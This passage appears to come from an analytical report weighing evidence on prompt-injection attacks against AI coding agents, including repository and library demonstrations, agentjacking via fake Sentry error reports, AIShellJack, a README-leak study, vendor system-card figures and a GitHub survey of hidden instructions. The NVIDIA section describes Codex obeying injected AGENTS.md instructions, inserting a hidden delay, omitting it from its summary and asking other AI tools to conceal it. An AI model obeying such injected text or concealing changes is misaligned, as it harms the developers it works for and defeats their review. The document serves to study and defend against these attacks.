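Part of the attack may no longer work, because GitHub's filter for Copilot's agent removes hidden comments. Either GitHub added the filter after Guan's attack or Guan got past it.

### A repository to run and a library to review

Two summer demonstrations targeted developers' own machines. The first came from 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI systems. In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) asked whether an attacker who controls only a public repository could run code on the computer of anyone who opens that repository with Claude Code.

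In one demonstration, the user asked Claude Code only to get a newly downloaded project running. Claude Code followed the setup notes, hit an error and applied the fix that the error message recommended. The fix started a script in the project that fetched text from an outside source and ran it as a command. This gave the attacker control of the machine with the developer's permissions.

Hall and Engelbrecht emphasise that the malicious command never appears in the repository, and they conclude that no scanner or human reviewer would catch it. That conclusion is too strong, because the script that fetches unknown text and runs it is in the repository, and a careful reviewer would object to it whatever the text was. They are right that Claude Code didn't object, at least in the run they describe.

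Other publications soon made the result sound larger. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards lists it under the title *AI Coding Assistant Claude Code Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026). The entry attributes the attack to researchers, but its title sounds like news of a break-in, and anyone who counts the monitor's entries as attacks will include this test. TechRadar applied the finding to most AI agents, although Hall and Engelbrecht report testing only Claude Code.

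In July, the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, published a second, much better documented demonstration in its *Exploit Brief*. Its researchers took a copy of geopy, an open-source library for looking up map coordinates, and added a malicious program disguised as a security checker. They also edited the documentation to recommend the checker. When the user asked Claude Code or Codex to test the library's security, the agent ran the malicious program as part of the test.

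The attacker in this scenario must control a library that the target will review, either as its maintainer or by breaking into the project. The attack doesn't require the user to have plugins, MCP servers or special configuration. Claude Code was in auto mode and Codex was in its equivalent, auto-review, so neither asked the user to approve every action.

AI Now built the attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it then worked unchanged on Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In some runs Sonnet 5 identified the added files as not part of the original library, and in others Opus 4.8 identified a mismatch between the program and its supposed source code. Both models ran the program anyway, so a user who read the log afterwards would have found both the warning and a record of the damage.

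The researchers also asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the code contained any injection attempts, and neither found one. Developers who ask an agent to check a project before letting it do anything else may therefore not be protected.

AI Now did not try to break out of a sandbox, so its test shows control only of the environment the agent runs in, which may be a container with nothing valuable inside. The test also shows that the safeguards in particular versions of two products let this program through. The institute draws a broader conclusion, that changes to the models cannot fix such flaws, and advises organisations not to let any agent that can execute code read untrusted data. That might be good advice for a power station. The researchers also believe that some variation of the attack may always work on any model, which a demonstration on four models can't establish.

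According to AI Now, neither vendor considers this kind of attack covered by its disclosure policy. The institute contacted both anyway and reports that neither replied.

### Marginal risk: what the injection adds

NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which the attacker starts with a much greater advantage, because the developer's program already depends on a malicious library. The company's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, wrote the small program, which prints a greeting. The developer asked Codex to change the greeting.

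When Codex built the program, the library ran and wrote a file called AGENTS.md, where projects keep standing instructions for coding agents. Codex treats that file as trusted. It followed the new instructions, inserted a five-minute delay into the program and left the delay out of its description of the change. It also added a note to the code, in which it asked other AI tools not to mention the delay in their summaries.

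According to a summary on NVIDIA's page, OpenAI acknowledged the report but concluded that the attack did not significantly raise the risk beyond that of a compromised dependency. NVIDIA labels the summary as AI-generated, so OpenAI's exact words may have been different. NVIDIA itself stresses that the attacker in its scenario can already run code.

OpenAI's objection is about marginal risk, which is what the injection lets attackers do beyond what they could already do from the same starting position. In NVIDIA's test this difference is small. The library is already part of the program, so its own code could add the five-minute delay. It could also edit the project's files directly, as it did when it wrote AGENTS.md.

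The injection still adds to what a malicious library could do alone. The delay that Codex wrote into the project's own code remains even if the developer later removes the library. The change also comes from an agent the developer trusts, and the accompanying description conceals it. An attacker could also ask the agent for a subtle weakness that fits the surrounding code, which would be hard to prepare in a library written before the attacker had seen the project. NVIDIA did not test that possibility, and OpenAI's reply, though convincing about a five-minute delay, is rather less so about a weakness of this kind.

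The added risk varies greatly between demonstrations. Without the injection, Guan's attacker could only write comments on GitHub, so practically all the harm comes from the injection. In the 0DIN test, a developer who followed the setup notes by hand would have run the same script and lost the same secrets. The agent adds risk only for developers who would have read the script first or would not have set up the project themselves. Hall and Engelbrecht did not compare the agent with people working alone, so the size of that group is unknown.

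The added risk in AI Now's case is less obvious, because someone who can alter a popular library can already attack everyone who runs it. The injection lets the attacker also reach more careful users, who have not run the library, when they ask an agent to check whether it is safe.

### The conditions that are missing

These four tests differ in how much anyone else could learn from them about their own risk:

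| Test | Agent mode | Model version | Number of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment and Control | Automated workflows | None found | None found |
| 0DIN | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| AI Now | Auto mode (Claude Code); auto-review (Codex) | Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8; GPT-5.5 | "Numerous", without a count |
| NVIDIA | Codex in an isolated environment, internet access off | None found | One scenario described |

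The most important omission in 0DIN's account is which mode the agent was running in. Hall and Engelbrecht write that nobody had to approve a suspicious command. That could mean Claude Code ran commands without asking for approval, or that it asked and the user approved commands that looked harmless. A user could have blocked the attack in the first case by turning approval back on, but in the second case approval was already on and had failed. They also don't mention a reply from Anthropic, which might have cleared this up.

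AI Now reports "numerous" successes but not the number of failures, so the attack could have worked twenty times in twenty attempts or twenty times in a thousand. An attacker who can poison a widely used library may not care much about the difference, since many agents will read it. But a developer needs both numbers to estimate the risk of one review, and researchers can only provide them by running the attack a fixed number of times and reporting every result.

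### Agentjacking: three numbers from live systems

In June 2026 the company Tenet Security reported an attack that had reached agents at real organisations. It went through Sentry, a service that collects error reports from websites and apps. A website that uses Sentry includes a public key in its code so that visitors' browsers can report errors. Anyone can copy the key and use it to send a false report.

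Some developers connect their coding agents to Sentry through an MCP server. When a developer makes an ordinary request to fix recent errors, the agent may read the false report, which Tenet had formatted to look like Sentry's own repair advice. The agent then downloads and runs the attacker's software with the developer's permissions. The attacker starts with a public key that, without an agent, could do little more than clutter a company's error list.

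Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (9 June 2026) opens by reporting 2,388 exposed organisations and more than 100 agents that acted on injected errors. Much of the coverage also cites a success rate of 85%, and the three figures measure different things.

Tenet found 2,388 organisations with usable Sentry keys in public places such as website code and search tools, according to HEAL Security's *New Agentjacking Attack Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent to Run Code*. Only 71 were among the million most popular websites. An outsider could send a false error report to any of the 2,388, but the figure doesn't measure how many had connected a coding agent to Sentry, or how many of those agents could run new software without approval. It could include organisations that have never used a coding agent, so it is too high as a count of organisations in Tenet's sample that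 were exposed to the attack. Tenet's search may also have missed other organisations with public keys.

In its opening summary, Tenet gives a count of more than 100 agents in "controlled testing" and claims confirmed execution at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. Hackread's *Agentjacking* changed the figure to more than 100 organisations. One company can have many agents, so the two counts need not match. AI Now's notes cite a 17 June version of Tenet's post whose title mentions one company's agent and "100+ More", which also suggests that the figure refers to agents.

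According to HEAL Security, Tenet's package checked these machines for environment variables, where developers often keep secrets, and looked at the sizes of certain configuration files and at network connections. It then sent Tenet's server a limited description of its findings, marked as a security scan for responsible disclosure. This gave Tenet evidence that secrets were accessible, apparently without copying them.

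A message from the package proves that the package ran. To attribute the run to an agent, Tenet also had to rule out developers who ran the command by hand and security companies that automatically download and run new packages from public registries. The count depends on these exclusions, but HEAL Security and Hackread don't explain how Tenet made them. The details the package sent back may have been enough to identify who or what ran it.

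It is also unclear which organisations, if any, agreed to the test. Pinggy's *Agentjacking* (2026) refers to more than 100 "consenting organizations" but gives no source for their consent. Tenet's opening summary does not mention consent, and "controlled" could just mean that Tenet controlled the package. The disclosure label on the messages suggests that the organisations had not agreed, since one that had would hardly need the label. The available evidence does not justify describing them as volunteers.

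If Tenet ran its software on other companies' computers without their consent, the test raises legal and ethical questions that Guan's and NVIDIA's tests do not. The lack of consent would also make the result more informative, because volunteers know that a test is coming and may configure their agents to suit it. When the attack succeeds against an unprepared developer who asks an agent to fix errors, it shows that such requests and vulnerable settings occur together in ordinary work.

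Accounts disagree about what the 85% success rate covers. HEAL Security gives it as an overall rate across leading coding agents, *Agentjacking* (Callahan, 2026) applies it to Claude Code alone, and Pinggy applies it to the 100 or so organisations. Pinggy's version is the hardest to believe. Tenet could count packages that reported back, but it would not normally know how many agents had read the false report and ignored it, and it would need that number to calculate a rate. The 85% more likely comes from tests on machines that Tenet could observe.

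Multiplying 2,388 by 85%, which gives about 2,030, therefore doesn't estimate how many organisations an attacker could take over. Dividing 100 by 2,388, which gives about 4%, doesn't produce a success rate either, because the accounts don't give the number of organisations to which Tenet sent a false report.

Tenet informed Sentry on 3 June. Sentry acknowledged the problem, added a filter for one specific string in Tenet's test and called the wider problem "technically not defensible" on its side. That claim has some merit because, as Pinggy points out, real error reports often contain code and repair notes, so Sentry can't easily tell a malicious report from a useful one. But the filter mainly stops Tenet's own test, and an attacker could use a different string. Sentry left the rest to the companies that make the models, and the accounts of the test include no reply from them.

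Writers who covered the story sometimes claimed more than Tenet did. Tech Jacks Solutions warned of "active exploitation" through 21 June, but noted on the same page that Tenet's figures were self-reported and single-source. HEAL Security, Hackread and Callahan describe no attacker other than Tenet, so the warning probably refers to Tenet's own test.

Tenet presented a sequel, "Ghostjacking", at the DEF CON security conference in August. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* reports that the attack succeeded nine times out of ten against Claude Code in a setup recommended by Cloudflare, an internet security company. Cloudflare's firewall records the requests it blocks word for word. An attacker can put instructions in a request that the firewall will block, and an agent will read them when someone asks it to review blocked traffic.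 If the agent has permission to change the company's internet settings, it can then redirect the company's website and email.

The same article opens with the claim that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. That figure seems to come from the share of those companies that use the products involved, which the article gives as 42% for Cloudflare and 48% for the monitoring service Datadog. If so, it is even weaker evidence of vulnerability than the Sentry count, because a company can use Datadog without publishing a key or letting an agent read its alerts, and its agents may have no authority to change anything. Tenet also found more than 2,700 public Datadog keys, a figure comparable to the 2,388 for Sentry and subject to the same reservations.

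### Four meanings of "reproduced"

Writers who call an attack "reproduced" may mean that the finder repeated it, that the vendor confirmed it, that outsiders repeated it, or that it also worked on other products or models. The last two are easy to confuse. Researchers who try their own attack on a second product learn how widely it applies, but nobody else has checked their work.

| Test | Finder repeated it | Vendor confirmed it | Outsiders repeated it | Carried over |
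|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment and Control | No count found | Yes, to judge by three bounties | None found | Yes, across three vendors' agents |
| 0DIN | Not stated | No reply reported | None found | Not reported |
| AI Now | Yes, without a count | No reply reported | None found, but the test files are public | Yes, to other Claude models and to Codex |
| NVIDIA | No count found | OpenAI acknowledged the report | None found | Not reported |
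| Tenet's agentjacking | Yes, by its own count | Sentry acknowledged the problem | None found | Yes, across Claude Code, Cursor and Codex |

Vendor confirmation is strongest for Comment and Control, because companies don't usually pay for attacks they can't verify. OpenAI's reply to NVIDIA is weaker evidence. OpenAI disputed the attack's importance but not whether it worked, which suggests that it accepted the result but doesn't show that it ran the test. Sentry could confirm that it accepts false error reports and passes them on, but not the decisive step, which happens inside another company's agent.

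Guan used a different entry point for each agent, so he showed that the general method carries over from one agent to another. AI Now's files worked unchanged on new models and on another company's product, so an attacker would not need to know which agent the target uses. Marzouk's IDEsaster research covered more products than either, and again one researcher did the testing.

The table lists no outside replication for any of the five, though other teams have come close. Meged attacked a related Claude Code workflow, and GMO Flatt Security independently warned that an attacker could manipulate Claude Code through workflows that process untrusted issues. Neither repeated Guan's test, but their work suggests that the weakness does not depend on one person's clever wording.

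Independent replication matters because several of the groups that reported these attacks have something to gain from alarming results. Tenet sells security for AI agents, and 0DIN advertises a scanner alongside its findings. AI Now doesn't sell a product, but it published its test as part of an argument against rapidly deploying AI for cyber defence. These interests don't make the results wrong, but a careful outsider who tried the same attacks and reported the failures would add more than another demonstration from the same companies.

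AI Now has made its demonstration the easiest to reproduce by publishing its test files, with a harmless program in place of the malicious one. A single failed attempt would not show that the original result was wrong, because Anthropic and OpenAI can change their services without notice and the same model can behave differently from one run to the next.

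## What controlled experiments measure

In a controlled experiment, researchers run many attacks under fixed conditions and count the failures as well as the successes, which most of the demonstrations did not do. They usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts under those conditions in which the agent followed the injected instructions.

Published attack success rates for coding agents range from 0% to about 90%. Newer models account for some of that range. The rest comes from researchers' choices about the injected text, what to count as success, whether the agent needed approval, and how many times the attacker could try.

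### AIShellJack: 314 requests in a file of coding rules

In September 2025, Liu and colleagues published AIShellJack, an automated test of Cursor and GitHub Copilot. They placed the injected text in a file of coding rules. Their software opened a project containing the file, asked the agent to reorganise the code according to the rules, and recorded the commands the agent ran in the next three minutes.

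Liu and colleagues built 314 injected requests from Atomic Red Team, an open library of small tests that companies use to check whether their security software detects attacks. The requests cover 70 techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. The researchers reworded descriptions that plainly identified a request as an attack, and used the same framing to make every request look like part of the job.

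Both editors ran in their most permissive auto-approve mode, with no list of forbidden commands. The team tested Cursor's automatic model choice on five projects, and two named models in each editor on one of those projects, written in TypeScript. Each request ran once in each of these nine combinations, for a total of 2,826 runs.

| Editor and model | Project | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
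| Cursor, automatic choice of model | Five projects | 66.9% to 84.1% |
| Cursor, Gemini 2.5 Pro | TypeScript | 73.9% or 76.8% |
| Cursor, Claude 4 Sonnet | TypeScript | 69.1% |
| GitHub Copilot, Claude 4 Sonnet | TypeScript | 52.2% |
| GitHub Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro | TypeScript | 41.1% |

Liu and colleagues give two figures for Gemini in Cursor. The lower one is more likely to be right because it makes the successes and failures add up to 100%.

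The "41% to 84%" that other writers quote is therefore the range across these combinations of editor and model. In Cursor, Gemini followed the injected instructions more often than Claude did, but in Copilot it followed them less often, so neither model was safer in both editors. The editor matters too, perhaps because each adds its own standing instructions and presents the rule file to the model differently. The highest figure came from Cursor's automatic mode, in which Cursor picks the model, so it can't be attributed to a particular model.

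The models date from May 2025 or earlier, and both companies have since replaced them. Finding out how today's Cursor would do requires rerunning the same 314 requests, because results from other tests with newer models don't show how much of the change comes from the model rather than the test.

### What AIShellJack counted as success

AIShellJack compared each command the agent ran with the command the request was meant to produce. It counted a run as a success if at least a fifth of the expected command's parts matched, or if anything matched beyond routine setup steps such as creating a folder. Two of the researchers checked 339 runs by hand and agreed with the software in 99.1% of cases, although these criteria sound very loose.

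In 89.6% of the successful attacks, the agent did everything the injected text asked, and in the rest it did only part. If that share holds for every combination, counting only completed actions would lower the highest success rate from 84% to about 75% and the lowest from 41% to about 37%.

Even a completed action was not always harmful. One request told the agent to overwrite a sensitive file with the file's own contents, which changes nothing. Many others asked for information about the machine, such as a list of its settings, which developers often ask agents for. In Cursor's automatic mode, these exploratory requests succeeded 91% of the time. Requests to send data out succeeded in 25 of 45 runs, or 56%, the lowest rate of the eleven categories. For someone worried about stolen passwords, 56% is closer to the relevant figure than 84%, although it rests on only nine different requests.

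In a small side experiment, Liu and colleagues took 20 of the requests and varied the frame around them, keeping Cursor's automatic mode and the scoring unchanged. With the original frame, 15 of the 20 succeeded. Moving the text elsewhere in the file raised this to 19. With one part of the frame removed, none succeeded, and with almost no frame, one did. If the team had used one of the weaker frames in the main experiment, it might have reported that Cursor resists nearly every attack.

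The user's wording made much less difference. Attacks still succeeded 15 to 19 times out of 20 when the researchers rephrased the task or changed it entirely, even when the prompt no longer mentioned the rule file. Some of the variation must be chance, because the researchers didn't repeat any run.

Failed attacks are harder to interpret. When Copilot with Gemini resisted, it usually ran ordinary development commands instead of following the injected request. Liu and colleagues did not collect the agents' reasoning, so it is unclear whether the model recognised the attack or just continued with other work. The resistance would probably hold up against better-written injections only if the model had recognised the attack.

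The researchers also tested an attack that avoids the terminal by asking the agent to write the unwanted command into the project's code. The agent did so in 277 of 314 tests. They conclude that such attacks don't need auto-approve mode, because developers routinely run their own code. But the experiment didn't test how often developers would catch the command by reading the changes first.

Liu and colleagues note that they used plain language and no disguise, so a skilled attacker might do better than 84%. On the other hand, the agents had permission to run everything and the user had asked them to follow the rule file, advantages that a stranger's comment on GitHub doesn't start with.

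### The README study

In March 2026, news sites reported that hidden instructions in README files made AI agents leak private data up to 85% of the time. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) reports leak rates of 84% for instructions phrased as direct commands and 91% for those placed two links away from the README. It also reports that all 15 human reviewers missed the hidden instructions.

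The figures come from Kao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *You Told Me to Do It*. They collected 500 READMEs from real projects in five programming languages and inserted a request to send a private file to an outsider. They then asked an agent to set up each project. For each condition, they averaged the results from three random samples of 200 READMEs.

Their test of success was stricter than AIShellJack's. The private file had to arrive at an outside server run by the researchers. An agent that refused, sent the wrong file or only pretended to send one counted as a failure. A success therefore includes both the action and the leak, which are steps four and five in Ana's story.

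The main experiments by Kao and colleagues used a single agent, Anthropic's computer-use agent running Claude Sonnet 3.7, so "AI agents" in the headline mostly refers to that one. The model is older than those in AIShellJack, and Anthropic had released several successors by the time the study appeared. Kao and colleagues also wanted to test Cursor and Copilot, but limits on automated access kept them from doing so systematically, so the 84% and 91% figures don't measure either product.

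The 91% also doesn't match the researchers' own summary, which gives a maximum of 85%. In both, text one or two links away worked better than text in the README itself, and deeper links worked less well. The more detailed results by number of links use only seven trials each, so one trial changes the rate by 14 percentage points. An upload succeeded in six of seven trials with no link and in all seven with one link, a difference that means very little.

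The kind of action made a larger difference. Without a link, the agent uploaded the file in six of seven trials but emailed it in only one of seven, although the attacker gets the same file either way. Kao and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to be careful with email but not with uploads, though they note that a more complicated action offers more chances to fail.

Kao and colleagues also ran a simulation with four other models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They gave the models a set of mock functions, some of which would have leaked data if they had been real. The models called one of these in 46% to 79% of trials. Since no data could leak, these rates measure only attempts, and the paper warns against comparing them with the main results.

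The researchers also report that all four agent programs attempted the injected task 100% of the time. That can't describe every run, since the Claude agent sometimes refused in the main experiments. One of the four, OpenDevin, prepared the transfer correctly but failed because its sandbox blocked outgoing traffic. The researchers attribute this failure to limited capability rather than security, though it could reasonably be counted as security because the sandbox kept the password on the developer's machine.

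The 15 reviewers were aged 23 to 30 at a European university, and most had technical backgrounds. Each read three READMEs, for a total of 45 reviews. Kao and colleagues asked them to point out sentences that needed clarifying, correcting or removing, and did not mention security. In 53.3% of the reviews, the readers made no comment on the injected text, and in another 40% they criticised only its grammar or style. In the remaining 6.6%, or three reviews, they expressed a vague feeling that something was inappropriate but did not identify the injection.

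The researchers deliberately didn't mention security, since a warning would have made the readers unusually alert. The result applies to casual reading and doesn't show how many developers would object if their agent asked permission to upload a private file, which is a more obvious warning sign than an odd sentence in a long document. The sample is also small. If 18% of such readers would normally spot the injection, there would still be about a one in twenty chance that nobody in a group of 15 did.

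Kao and colleagues also asked several models, in one short question, whether a README was safe. Their results are more mixed than their conclusion that no detector was reliable. GPT-4o flagged 90% of the READMEs with injected text and none of the harmless ones. It did badly only when the text was in a linked file, flagging 30%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model behind the agent they attacked, flagged just 30% even when the text was in the README.

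### What developers report about their own models

AI companies usually publish a system card when they release a model, a long report on the model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's cards have included attack success rates for coding since at least Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic lists coding there among the settings where it tested "adaptive attackers", which change their text in response to earlier failures. According to VentureBeat, the attacker is an AI system that gets up to 200 attempts and improves through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error.

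AIShellJack tried each request once, so a success rate after 200 adaptive attempts applies to a much more determined attacker. The table combines the coding results with others that the press often reports alongside them. Extended thinking is a setting that lets the model reason longer before it acts.

| Model | Setting | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Coding | 0.7% | 17.5% within 200 | Off |
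| Opus 4.5, extended thinking | Coding | 0.3% | 10.0% within 200 | Off |
| Opus 4.6, with or without extended thinking | Coding | 0% | 0% within 200 | Off |
| Opus 4.6, extended thinking | Operating a computer's screen | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Off |
| Opus 4.6, extended thinking | Operating a computer's screen | Not given | 57.1% within 200 | On |
| Opus 4.5 | General use of tools | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10; 63% within 100 | Not given |
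| Opus 4.8 | General use of tools | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | Not given |
| Opus 5 | General use of tools | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | Not given |

The coding figures for Opus 4.5 come from *Hardening the Agentic Perimeter*, a post on the community site CoderLegion. The post also gives the 0% figure for Opus 4.6, and VentureBeat independently reports the same result from the February 2026 card.

Opus 4.6 did far worse when it operated a computer through its screen. The extra safeguards helped, but they only reduced the attacker's success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. A company that uses the same model in both settings needs both numbers, because the model can be the safest tested in one and alarmingly vulnerable in the other.

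Journalists have confused results from different test settings. VentureBeat presents 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0% as Opus 4.5's results in coding, but The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* attributes the same figures to a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. The Decoder is almost certainly right, because Anthropic covers Gray Swan's tool-use benchmark and the coding tests in separate sections, and CoderLegion's coding figures are quite different. The mistake makes Opus 4.5 look several times easier to attack in coding than Anthropic found it to be.

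The results for Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, need similar care. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes a passage that puts the attack success rate after 15 attempts at 2.0% for Opus 5, 16.5% for Muse Spark and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* describes this as a general test by Gray Swan, and adds that attacks on browser agents failed in all 129 test scenarios. Neither result is a success rate for attacks on coding assistants specifically. The quoted passage also comes from Anthropic, whose model did best, so the comparison is less convincing than it would be from one of the other companies.

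Newer models can be easier to attack than older ones. The personal page cozypet, citing Anthropic's model card, reports that attackers succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 9.6% of cases after 100 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark, compared with 6.0% for the older Opus 4.7. Anthropic disclosed this decline in resistance in the card's summary. A company that tested its setup with one model would have to test again after an upgrade, and cloud services may upgrade the model without the company requesting it.

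The 0% for coding means only that one automated attacker never found a way to inject text into Opus 4.6 in the scenarios that Anthropic chose. AI Now's disguised security checker later ran on Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, in a situation that those scenarios may not have included. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes of its alignment tests, which look for unwanted behaviour, that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

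Outsiders can run some tests themselves, including *CodeIPI*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). It gives a coding agent 35 tasks with injected text and 10 harmless ones. The agent works in a container with fake secrets and no network, so the test can show that the agent looked for a secret but not that an attacker would have received it. In the published runs, an instruction warns the agent about injection, which is itself a safeguard. With 35 tasks, one extra success changes the rate by almost three percentage points.

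The harmless tasks are few but important, because an agent that refused every task or flagged every README would get a perfect score for resistance and be useless. AISI reports that no run produced a false alarm. AIShellJack did not measure false alarms, so it can't show whether Copilot's lower attack success rate comes with more of them.

Public competitions draw on many people with different ideas, who will find wordings that one research team or one automated attacker would miss. Maloyan and Namiot cite HackAPrompt, a global contest that documented 29 attack techniques, and TensorTrust, which collected more than 500,000 examples of attacks and defences from the public. But these counts don't measure how often attacks succeed, and contestants' most successful entries are a poor guide to what an ordinary stranger's text would do to a coding agent.

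### A hundred attempts at 1%

An attack that rarely succeeds in one attempt can be likely to succeed over many. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

This is the right calculation for dice, but it predicts the published results badly:

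| Model and setting | One attempt | Number of attempts | If independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, coding | 0.7% | 200 | 75% | 17.5% |
| Opus 4.5, general use of tools | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, general use of tools | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 5, general use of tools | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The reported rates are all lower, and the gap grows with the number of attempts. The most likely reason is that a single-attempt rate averages over very different scenarios. The model may have a real weakness in some scenarios but none that the attacker can find in others.

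In the extreme case where an attack always works in one of 100 scenarios and never works in the other 99, the average success rate for one attempt is 1%. It is still 1% after 100 attempts in every scenario, because repeating the attack doesn't change the outcome in any of them.

If the chance of success in scenario i is p_i, the attacker succeeds within n attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p_i)^n. This probability rises steeply at first and then levels off as p_i grows, so its average over unequal scenarios is always lower than the result of putting the average p_i into the formula. Opus 4.5's coding figures would fit a case where attacks succeed 4% of the time in 17.5% of scenarios and never in the others. The average success rate for one attempt would be 17.5% × 4%, or 0.7%, and after 200 attempts the attacker would have succeeded in practically all the vulnerable scenarios. This is only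 an illustration, since other mixtures would also fit.

If adaptive attackers learn from each failure, their later attempts are more likely to succeed than their first, and the calculation for independent attempts could instead come out too low. In the published results, this effect was evidently too weak to offset the scenarios in which every attempt failed.

A real attacker may be able to make the failed attempts in private by buying access to the same coding agent, practising on a copy of the project and posting only the version that works. If the attacker can copy the target's setup, the success rate after 200 attempts may be a better guide to how a single posted text will perform than the rate after one. It is less useful when the attacker doesn't know which agent or settings the target uses.

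Dependence also matters when one text reaches many developers. Suppose it reaches 100 people's agents and succeeds 1% of the time on average. If the outcomes are independent, there is a 63% chance that somebody gets hit, and usually only one or two people do. If all 100 use the same model in the same way, the outcome may be nearly all or nothing, with a 1% chance that everyone gets hit and a 99% chance that nobody does. The expected number of victims is one in both cases, but an attack that hits all 100 would be much worse for the company that makes the agent than an attack that hits one or two.

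### "Over 85%": where one number came from

In a review published in January 2026, Maloyan and Namiot surveyed 78 earlier studies. They state that they did not repeat any of the experiments, so they had no failure rates of their own to report. The review is widely cited for the claim that all major coding agents fail against prompt injection more than 85% of the time, but it doesn't support that claim.

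The figure of 85% has two meanings in the review. In the summary, it refers to adaptive attackers getting past state-of-the-art defences more than 85% of the time. The evidence is a table of six detection systems, which scan text for injections and are not coding agents. Maloyan and Namiot attribute the table to a study by Nasr and colleagues. Attacks on the six systems succeeded between 78% and 93% of the time, and only three of the rates are above 85%. The average is about 86%, which may be where the summary's wording came from.

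The review also cites MCPSecBench, a test of 17 types of attack on systems that use MCP, in which more than 85% of attacks "compromise at least one platform". An attack type counts toward that figure even if it works on only one platform, so the overall success rate could be much lower. For example, if researchers tried 20 types of attack on five products, and 17 of the types each worked on exactly one product, then 85% of the types would compromise at least one product, but only 17 of the 100 combinations would succeed.

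The popular version changes "at least one platform" to "all major coding agents" and treats a share of attack types as a failure rate. It also conflicts with the review's own ratings, which put Claude Code's overall vulnerability at "low" and Gemini CLI's at "medium". The Claude Code rating is now dated, because Maloyan and Namiot based it partly on mandatory confirmation of the agent's actions, and Claude Code now normally starts in auto mode.

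The review also misreports AIShellJack's results, presenting data theft as the most successful category of attack when it was the least successful. Maloyan and Namiot report success rates of 84% for data theft, the highest, and 41% for methods of keeping long-term access, the lowest. In the original paper, those two figures are for combinations of editor, model and project. Liu and colleagues found success rates of 55.6% for data theft and 62.7% for keeping access.

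Several unrelated results in this field are near 85%. Kao and colleagues report 85% as the highest success rate for one agent reading poisoned READMEs, and Tenet reported the same figure for false error messages sent through Sentry. The researchers attacked different things and counted success in different ways, so the similar figures don't confirm one another.

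## Planted instructions found on GitHub and the web

Researchers have to search the places where agents read to learn whether strangers write injected text. These searches find planted instructions, meaning public text aimed at an AI system, whether or not any agent has read or obeyed it. Some are attacks, but most serve other purposes.

The search most relevant to coding agents is the GitHub study that Nakibly and Babo published in November 2026. They examined 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments, along with the READMEs of the two million repositories with the most stars. In the issues, pull requests and comments, they confirmed 2,281 pieces of hidden text addressed to AI systems, or 16 per million items. Another 107 repositories had such text in their READMEs. Attacks accounted for 43 of the findings in issues and pull requests and four of those in READMEs.

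### How the GitHub search worked

Nakibly and Babo collected every public issue and pull request created between June and September 2026, about 95 million. For comments, and for earlier months back to August 2025, they used GH Archive, a public record of activity on GitHub. The archive has large gaps. In August 2026 it held only about 2% as many issues as their own collection.

The first search covered one month of GitHub and used 3,721 phrases typical of prompt injection. Excluding the output of AI review tools and text by repository owners left 123 matches, of which 116 were false alarms. Some were ordinary English that happened to match, and others came from security reports quoting an attack or developers testing a filter.

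They therefore searched for concealment instead of wording. Their software extracted hidden HTML comments, and two language models and a manual review then narrowed the results:

| Stage | Items left |
|---|---|
| Issues, pull requests and comments scanned | 142,716,078 |
| Contain hidden text, apart from routine software markers | 4,902,477 |
| Flagged by a small, fast model | 34,448 |
| Kept by a stronger model | 13,141 |
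| Not copied entirely from a project's template | 5,251 |
| Confirmed by hand | 2,281 |

The template check removed 60% of what the stronger model had kept. Many projects give contributors a template to fill in, with hidden guidance that GitHub copies into every new issue or pull request. If the guidance tells AI agents to identify themselves, a search that ignores templates counts it once per pull request and wrongly attributes each copy to the contributor.

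The manual review mattered even more for attacks. The models had labelled 1,019 of the remaining items as attacks, but the reviewers confirmed only 32 of these. They found another 11 attacks among items the models had put in a milder category. Relying on the models' labels would have produced a count more than twenty times as high as the reviewers' count. A second reviewer independently labelled 243 items, including all 43 attacks, but the paper doesn't report how often the two reviewers agreed.

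Manual review can't recover anything the models overlooked. The small screening model was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which obeyed several of the attacks when Nakibly and Babo later tested it as an agent. They had taken precautions during screening, such as marking the hidden text as data and telling the model never to follow it. Even so, a text that could hijack Luna might also have made Luna classify it as harmless, so the study may have missed some effective attacks.

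### Orchestration and the other uses of hidden text

Nakibly and Babo sorted the 2,281 findings into four uses:

| Use | Findings | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | 1,519 | 67% | A project's agents leave notes for one another |
| Content override | 374 | 16% | A developer asks the team's AI reviewer to write in Japanese |
| Defensive | 345 | 15% | A project tells contributors' agents to leave the human's section of a form alone |
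| Attack | 43 | 2% | An outsider asks a project's agent to reveal an access token |

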